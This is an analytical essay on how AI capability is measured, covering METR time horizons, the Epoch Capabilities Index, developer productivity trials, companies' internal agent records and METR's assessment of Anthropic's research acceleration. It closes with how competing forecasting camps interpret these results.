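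The gap between judgement and execution also appears within a single system. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to "verifiable tasks", on which success is easy to check.

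"Judgement" covers several abilities, however, and AI systems don't lack all of them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The paper also mentions an analysis that rated AI's taste in designing experiments above that of human experts, and found that AI's ability to direct its own research had doubled every three months since December 2025. A suite could therefore show AI ahead of people or behind them, depending on which part of research it tested.

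Tasks that need expert grading are rare in suites partly because the grading takes so much time. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs for each AI system. A program can grade them all, but if an expert spent half an hour on each, grading one system would take 500 hours. Experts also disagree, so a careful study would need more than one grade for each run. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 reduced this work for one of its five tasks by taking the task from a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated (METR, 2026). Researchers can reuse such ratings for every new system, but they then measure agreement with those particular raters.

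*Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that engineers save a copy of the code and a rough description of the goal before starting a real programming job. Afterwards, an AI system would turn the description and the finished work into a test task with grading criteria, which someone who has just done the job should be able to check quickly. This would reduce the work of grading, but it would still favour jobs that end with a finished product over decisions whose value becomes clear only much later.

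Slow feedback also makes these skills harder to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, and automatic checking also makes a task easy to include in a benchmark. Suites therefore probably contain too many of the tasks on which AI improves fastest. The size of that bias is unknown. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, and a few ratings of "below" or "above the bar" aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

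### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to avoid dependence on any one suite by combining many. Its formula extends the one for joining an old test to a new one:

s = σ(a(θ − b))

Here s is the expected score, and θ and b are again the system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The extra number, a, describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates θ, b and a together by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores.

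If a benchmark has an a of 1, a system that scores 27% is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 88% is about two units above it, so they are about three units apart. If a is 2, the same scores put them only about 1.5 units apart. The index can still be used to track progress after a benchmark saturates, as long as some systems have taken both that benchmark and others. It also covers more subjects than METR's chart.

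But Epoch AI's index lacks the main advantage of METR's measure, a unit that people understand. Its zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version and 150 after Epoch AI changed the scale. An employer can't tell from a ten-point gain which tasks a system can now do. Each benchmark also enters the calculation as a single score, so the index can't account for which questions a system got right.

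Commentators sometimes convert ECI scores back into time horizons, which produces figures in hours that are no longer connected to actual tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that such conversions give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures for its internal work.

### Whether capability has a scale at all

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that neither the ECI nor the time horizon can show how fast AI capability is growing, because capability has no scale with equal steps. Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires such a scale, which statisticians call an interval scale. Mathematics exam scores don't form one, because going from 40% to 60% may take much more or much less learning than going from 60% to 80%. The scores can still show that one student is probably better than another.

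The ECI's intervals between systems come from the logistic function σ. Other S-shaped functions could fit the scores about as well and would space the systems differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture. A larger problem is that the index assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the systems.

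Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis doubts that it measures capability. The time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder, so each equal step in difficulty might double it. Steady improvement in ability would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes on TH1.1 after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If these horizons were literal amounts of capability, the gain between the two versions would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

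Lewis's account of human time fits METR's software tasks better than the jobs that Mertens and colleagues studied, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. It is also compatible with METR's chart, which uses a logarithmic axis. On that axis, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, a large but not absurd step.

Lewis suggests that a shared fault may explain why the ECI and METR's horizons both appear to speed up in 2024, an agreement that people often take as confirmation of each measure. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate systems more sharply, steady progress will look faster once systems reach them. The ECI also gained many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning starting in 2024. Lewis found that benchmarks released since then separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. These benchmarks also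 test what the new "reasoning" models of that period were built to do well.

The dates don't fit very well with the explanation that a join between short and long tasks caused the faster growth in METR's chart. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, beyond the very short tasks, which take at most about 30 seconds. METR's early work also found faster growth in 2024, when its suite contained only the longer tasks. That result came from few systems and could be noise, but the join can't have caused it.

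Lewis's case is stronger when applied to the ECI, even though the index uses the number a to correct for benchmarks that separate systems more sharply. Epoch AI's method pulls the benchmarks' values of a towards each other to keep them stable, which weakens the correction. Lewis finds that without this pull, the newer benchmarks are about twice as sharp as the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If two is the right figure, the index would overstate progress on the newer benchmarks by about a third (2/1.5). An error of that size could make steady progress appear to accelerate, but not to double in speed.

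Reasoning models arrived in the same year as the reasoning benchmarks, so a real acceleration would look much like an artefact of the new tests. Lewis calls the evidence for an artefact "far from conclusive". One of Epoch AI's checks is consistent with an artefact, because WeirdML, a separate machine-learning benchmark, showed no acceleration. A subset of mathematics benchmarks did show acceleration, but most of those were also new. A better test would give one unchanging set of varied tasks to systems from before and after 2024, although developers have withdrawn many of the older systems.

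The best reply to Lewis's broader argument is that many useful questions don't need an interval scale of capability. We can ask whether AI can complete half of a defined set of week-long tasks, and when it first does, without such a scale. We can also measure lags between domains. If computer use reaches a given horizon two years after programming does, the lag is still two years however the scale is stretched or squeezed, provided the human times in both domains are sound. Even the size of a gain in hours can be meaningful when an hour of completed work has a known value.

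Claims about acceleration don't have this protection, and people now base important conclusions on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes Anthropic's progress on the ECI. If an ECI point at today's level represented half as much real improvement as a point in 2024, the same data would show no acceleration. The acceleration is too recent for the 2024 change in benchmarks to have caused it, and METR also drew on inside information about Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check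 how much of the conclusion depends on the index.

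## Comparisons with real work

Researchers have two main ways to test whether progress on benchmark tasks carries over to ordinary work. They can run experiments in which people or AI systems do real jobs, and they can study companies' records of the work employees give to AI agents.

### Do AI tools speed up experienced developers?

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 repairs and improvements that they planned to make to large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. A typical task took about two hours. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude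 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, but a long horizon doesn't guarantee that a tool saves time. Suppose a developer tries AI first and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. The expected time is

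c + (1 − p)T

where T is the time the task takes by hand, p is the chance that the AI's work is usable, and c is the time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking. AI saves time only if c is less than pT. On a two-hour task with an even chance of success, c has to be under an hour. If a maintainer who knows the code could do the same task in 20 minutes, c has to be under 10 minutes. METR chose developers who knew their projects very well, so the trial set a demanding test for AI.

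Those tools are now long out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, reports that newer systems do speed developers up materially. METR's fuller account, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), describes a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

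METR thinks the true effect was larger. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it by hand. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to about 17%.

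Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If a developer has three agents working on three tasks during the same hour, it is unclear whether each task took the developer an hour or 20 minutes. METR concluded that this trial design had become unreliable and turned to other methods, such as automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is consistent with the direction of METR's chart, on which the best horizon grew about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It provides little evidence about the chart's growth rate, because the two trials had different participants and different biases, and a percentage of time saved can't be converted into a horizon.

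The first trial also cast doubt on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are cheaper to collect. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

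### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Automatic scoring usually checks whether a program works. Software maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with tests.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the human developers, but none was ready to merge into the project without changes. METR estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. The agent's work therefore had some value, but a pass-or-fail test overstated that value.

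METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, the now discredited set of Python repair tasks. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

Code reviewers also disagree with each other, so METR included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR scaled the AI results to this baseline, so that an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. Without this adjustment, rejections due to reviewers' ordinary strictness and inconsistency would have counted against the AI.

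The agents had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But the result does mean that a test score is a poor estimate of how much AI-written code a project could accept without further work.

A stricter standard can shorten a time horizon considerably. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks of a given length, but only half of its passing solutions are usable. Its success rate falls to 30%, and its odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.43. With a β of 0.8, its 50% horizon becomes almost five times shorter. If half of the passing solutions were unusable at every task length, an 80% horizon would not exist, because even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time.

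The effect on the trend depends on whether the share of passing solutions that are usable changes over time. If it stayed at about half, the ranking of the systems would not change, but every gain in percentage points would be halved. In METR's data, maintainer approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, although this estimate is less certain than the estimate of the overall gap.

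FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison, so even the best system tested failed about half of the tasks.

Comparing that score with a higher one on an older benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading, because the tasks differ too. METR's March study is better evidence of that effect because METR graded the same changes both ways. FrontierCode is useful because it can show whether newer systems are producing more code that maintainers would accept.

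### A test on one employer's own work

Epoch AI made a more direct comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

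GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This pair is enough to show that systems with similar index scores can differ in how useful they are to an employer. An index averages over many skills, so two systems with different strengths can get the same score, but a particular job uses only some of those skills.

The same pair can't show that the index fails to predict real work. If real-work scores rose steadily from 20% for the weakest systems on the index to 80% for the strongest, and individual systems typically landed about 10 points above or below that line, the correlation between the index and real work would be high, at about 0.87. Yet nearly a quarter of pairs with identical index scores would still differ by 17 points or more on real work. The index would therefore be of little help to an employer choosing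 between two leading models, though it would be very informative for comparing models from 2023 and 2026.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Under the assumptions Miller uses to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs, Epoch AI would need about 30 tasks to reliably detect a true difference of 17 points. Collecting that many is expensive because the tasks are graded by hand. The tasks also come from a single research organization, and a company that builds mobile games might rank the two models in the opposite order.

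Despite these limits, the test shows a problem that the index does not. The models came close to an employee's standard on average but missed it on every task. If a small share of each piece of work is wrong and an expert has to find it, a model that averages 82% may save much less than 82% of the expert's time.

### What company records show

AI companies can observe far more real work than an outside researcher can assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analyses tasks that the company's research staff delegated to coding agents. An AI classifier read the sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

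Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across the groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November follow-up used an updated method and counted only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

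| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large. The October level is nevertheless far below what METR's chart would suggest for systems with horizons of many hours.

The two OpenAI reports also use different definitions of success. In September, OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that description and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Counting assisted work as a success overstates what agents could do alone, but counting every intervention as a failure probably understates it, because researchers sometimes step in to save time or because they have changed their minds about the goal.

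#### How delegation changes the numbers

OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability, because its researchers choose what to delegate and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at.

The bias can be large because success varies so much by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any agent improving.

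OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs between January and August. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would push success rates down. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than one in March. The net direction of the bias is unknown.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, can also distort a success rate. If a third of tasks had unclear outcomes and only 20% of those had succeeded, a reported rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of about 37%. A change in the share of unclear cases could also look like a change in ability.

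OpenAI could reduce the problem by calculating a success rate for each type of work and averaging the rates with fixed weights. It could also save a random sample of old assignments and give them to newer agents. The sample would then serve as a benchmark of work that people had needed done.

#### From success rates to internal horizons

METR's formula can convert OpenAI's four percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' time ranges. One version fits a separate slope (β) for each month, and the other assumes a slope of 0.8 for both.

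| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 50% horizon, β = 0.8 | 34 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 4.3 times |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% horizon, β = 0.8 | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 4.3 times |

The 50% horizon in October is about two hours with either separate slopes or a common slope, a fairly solid result if the classifier's judgements are accurate. The growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain, because 80% is far above any of the four success rates. It hardly grew in seven months with separate slopes, but with a common slope it doubled every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest suite.

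Google released comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model. Naam calculates that one converted benchmark horizon, 26.7 hours, is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the table's rough estimates for October.

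Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although agents were automating some components of the work with people still involved.

Other records suggest that agents are useful despite these short horizons. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices. By October it was $2,400, according to EconoTimes, though more expensive models account for some of the increase. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. But heavy use is weak evidence of reliability, because a tool that often fails can still be worth that much if its failures are easy to spot and the computation is cheap compared with a researcher's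 time.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In November 2026, Naam compared the internal horizons with those that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The predicted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly mislead people about current AI and how fast it will grow.

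The comparison needs a benchmark horizon for each model, and METR has not measured every model. Naam therefore relies on a conversion from the ECI. Such a conversion starts with systems that have both an index score and a METR horizon, and fits a line such as

log₂ h = a + b × ECI

The line then gives a horizon for any newer system with an index score. Naam's ratio is that horizon divided by the one from a company's internal records.

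The larger ratios of 133 and 177 compare the internal records with an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system available on 1 September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer test because they compare each internal record with an estimate for the model concerned. If Naam used the same internal horizons both times, those matched estimates were between six and seven hours, so about a factor of four in the larger ratios comes from comparing different models.

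One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting index scores to horizons does add error, especially for systems beyond the range used to fit the line. If the horizon doubled with every five points on the index, a score 10 points too high would make the horizon four times too long. But the score would have to be about 25 points too high to explain the whole 33-fold gap.

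METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra provides a check that doesn't use the ECI. The model's 50% horizon on TH2 is about 40 hours, or one working week. With a β of 0.8, this implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours, close to the matched estimates from the ECI. The agreement is only approximate because the human times on TH2 are mostly experts' guesses, but the ECI is still unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

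Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. An Anthropic lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which involve the best system from any company. It can't explain the matched ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for those same models.

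The third objection, about impossible tasks, is more serious. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, but people at work sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such cases. If 10% of assignments are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon becomes 2.4 times shorter at a β of 0.8. With 15% impossible, it becomes almost six times shorter. With more than 20%, no agent or person could have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and would become only about 1.6 times shorter with 15% impossible tasks.

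OpenAI could find out how much this matters by estimating how often its own researchers complete similar assignments. Most of the gap would remain if they succeeded 95% of the time, but the comparison at 80% would be almost meaningless if they succeeded only 82% of the time.

Different ways of measuring human time could explain more of the gap. METR's human times come from skilled people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on one set of real tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that METR would label as five hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. An agent that succeeded on the same work would then appear to have a horizon five times shorter. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify how well its imagined person knows the code.

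The remaining explanations are real shortcomings of AI. Research assignments are often vague and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and the results have to satisfy a colleague instead of a test program. METR's studies of merged code found that this last requirement alone produces a large gap. Naam is therefore right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of a job they can delegate without supervision. But the 33-fold ratio doesn't mean that METR's measurements of its own tasks were off by a factor of 33, because part of the ratio probably comes from impossible assignments and a different way of measuring time.

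Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the weaker of his two arguments, because the growth of an 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. As the March and October figures show, a different assumption can change that growth from almost nothing to more than fourfold. The internal trend would also look too slow if researchers delegated harder tasks as agents improved.

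### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has released less detailed records than OpenAI, but it let METR examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

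METR based its conclusion that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

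That range is so wide because it depends on how the index converts gains near the top of a benchmark into ability. The logistic formula counts a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75 units of ability and a rise from 50% to 55% as only 0.20. If the tasks in a benchmark are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, the two gains should count equally. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so estimates of recent progress depend more on these top-end gains than estimates of earlier progress do. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore depends on the index spacing systems correctly near its upper end, where the data constrain it least.

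The inference also depends on an accurate starting rate. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier scores understated real progress of 13.5 points a year, the ratio is 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

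The estimate also depends on which recent models are included. Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, the data could show a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible. METR dated a model that Anthropic never released by when most of the company's employees gained access to it. According to Brinsa, METR had scores for the unreleased models but did not try them itself.

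Even a perfect index would not show what caused the acceleration. METR (2026) noted in July that attributing progress on the ECI or the time horizon to AI also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. In the Anthropic assessment, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

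In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run, or find that none of the extra experiments was useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Those were presumably the less promising ones, so running more experiments need not speed up progress by the same amount.

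METR limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks and called the link to broader ability uncertain. AP (2026) omitted that limit when it summarized the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. The limit is important because agents' success can vary widely by task. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models. If progress is similarly uneven at Anthropic, the least automated steps could slow development overall while scores on well-specified tasks keep rising.

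Besides the index, METR drew on measures of intermediate steps in model training, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These could confirm an acceleration without any assumption about how an index spaces its scores. Anthropic redacted them, among other items, on the grounds that they could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

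## How opposing camps read the same results

METR's assessment of Anthropic convinced some readers, but not others, that AI will soon transform the world. The time-horizon chart has divided people similarly since 2025. Most of them accept METR's numbers but disagree about what the numbers imply.

The argument from the chart to a fast transformation has four premises:

1. The trend on the suite is real.
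2. The suite stands for the work that matters, so progress on it means similar progress on real jobs, or at least on AI research.
3. The trend will continue, at the same rate or faster.
4. A given horizon brings a given consequence. For example, once AI can do year-long programming projects, companies will no longer need human programmers.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. But rejecting a premise doesn't show that change will be slow, because other evidence could still point to a fast transformation.

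In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues predict that "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

| | Is the trend on the suite real? | Does the suite represent the work that matters? | Will the trend continue? | Does a given horizon have a known effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who extrapolate | Yes | Well enough for AI research | Yes, and it may speed up | They expect a large effect but are unsure which horizon brings it |
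| "Normal technology" view | They don't dispute it | No | Most benchmarks will soon saturate | No |
| Critics of the measurement | Only that AI is improving | No | The chart can't tell us | The chart can't tell us |
| Thomas Kwa of METR | Yes, over the long run | Partly | Probably, up to about a month | No |

### Forecasters who extrapolate the trend

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of such forecasts, describes METR's measure as the main input to the scenario's timeline.

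A year later, the same group acknowledged flaws in METR's trend but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, brought the date forward by cutting his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

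Unlike the shorter doubling time, the lower requirement is a claim about the trend's consequences rather than the trend itself. It removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes, because it extended the fast trend and impressed Kokotajlo. This isn't necessarily double counting, since a system can be more useful than its horizon indicates. But an impression of one system is weak evidence about how long a horizon AI would need before a company could do without programmers.

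The forecast also assumes that doublings will get faster. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which is nearly 11 doublings short of a working year of about 2,000 hours. At a steady four months each, those doublings would take until late 2029, whereas Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028. Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that there is little data on this assumption and that the model is extremely sensitive to it. Changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

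The required horizon is just as uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, questions whether very long tasks are a separate kind of task. Several people would find it nearly impossible to split the work of fixing one failing test, but a month-long project usually divides into parts, and a years-long one almost always does. If every large project divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Lowering the required horizon from 2,000 hours to 80 would remove 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at four months per doubling. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

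By August, the forecasters trusted the chart less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their horizon-based method had "huge weaknesses", partly because an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the method estimates how quickly u − 1 doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling and to 3 after another. This avoids the awkward step of inferring usefulness from task lengths, but it needs good measurements of uplift, and developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

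In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

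Such a surprising result could mean that the earlier model was too cautious or that the new estimate is too high. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, which is less than the 1.7 that the forecasters attribute to AI alone. Lifland and colleagues mention METR's range and say their argument depends on METR being right, but their central forecast uses 1.7.

Mowshowitz extrapolates from the same assessment and concludes that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, may be less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, and the companies could stop. He writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard METR looked for bottlenecks or what it ruled out.

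In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) predicts superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate is also about twofold, but its range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

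### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI is improving but expect its effects to spread gradually. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that disappointment with GPT-5 was not a good reason to adopt their view. Fast-rising benchmark scores are not a good reason to abandon it either, because Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters mainly about what happens after AI becomes capable.

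In a 2026 comment on Anthropic's records of how much of its research work AI does, Narayanan lists several things that people tend to confuse. Delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and automating single tasks is different from automating a whole process. Even automating a whole process does not necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress is not necessarily self-reinforcing.

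Narayanan's main evidence comes from programming. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and they release software only moderately faster. He says it is unclear whether the software has become better for its users. He expects the same pattern in other office jobs, with AI doing any work that people understand well enough to specify, and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

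The programming example is good evidence against the idea that companies can do without programmers once AI writes the code. It is weaker evidence that the benefits are small, because nobody has measured them well. Narayanan's own team found that agents doing open-ended research lacked creativity and judgement. This would help his case, but he gives it little weight because AI may soon overcome these limits.

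He relies instead on the observation that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. But he also says that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, this part of his argument is difficult to test, because it will be hard to tell for years whether AI-led research has escaped this pattern.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) limits the normal-technology view to a world without a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. The forecasters expect that discontinuity within 2 to 10 years. Their reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls it the biggest disagreement between the two camps. Better measurements of today's systems would narrow this dispute only if they showed whether automating research tasks speeds up research as a whole.

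Kapoor responded to METR's November 2026 results on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the addition of more creative tasks, was not surprised that AI fell short on them, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. The results fit his view, but they are not evidence of a lasting limit, given that evaluation design has improved over the past year.

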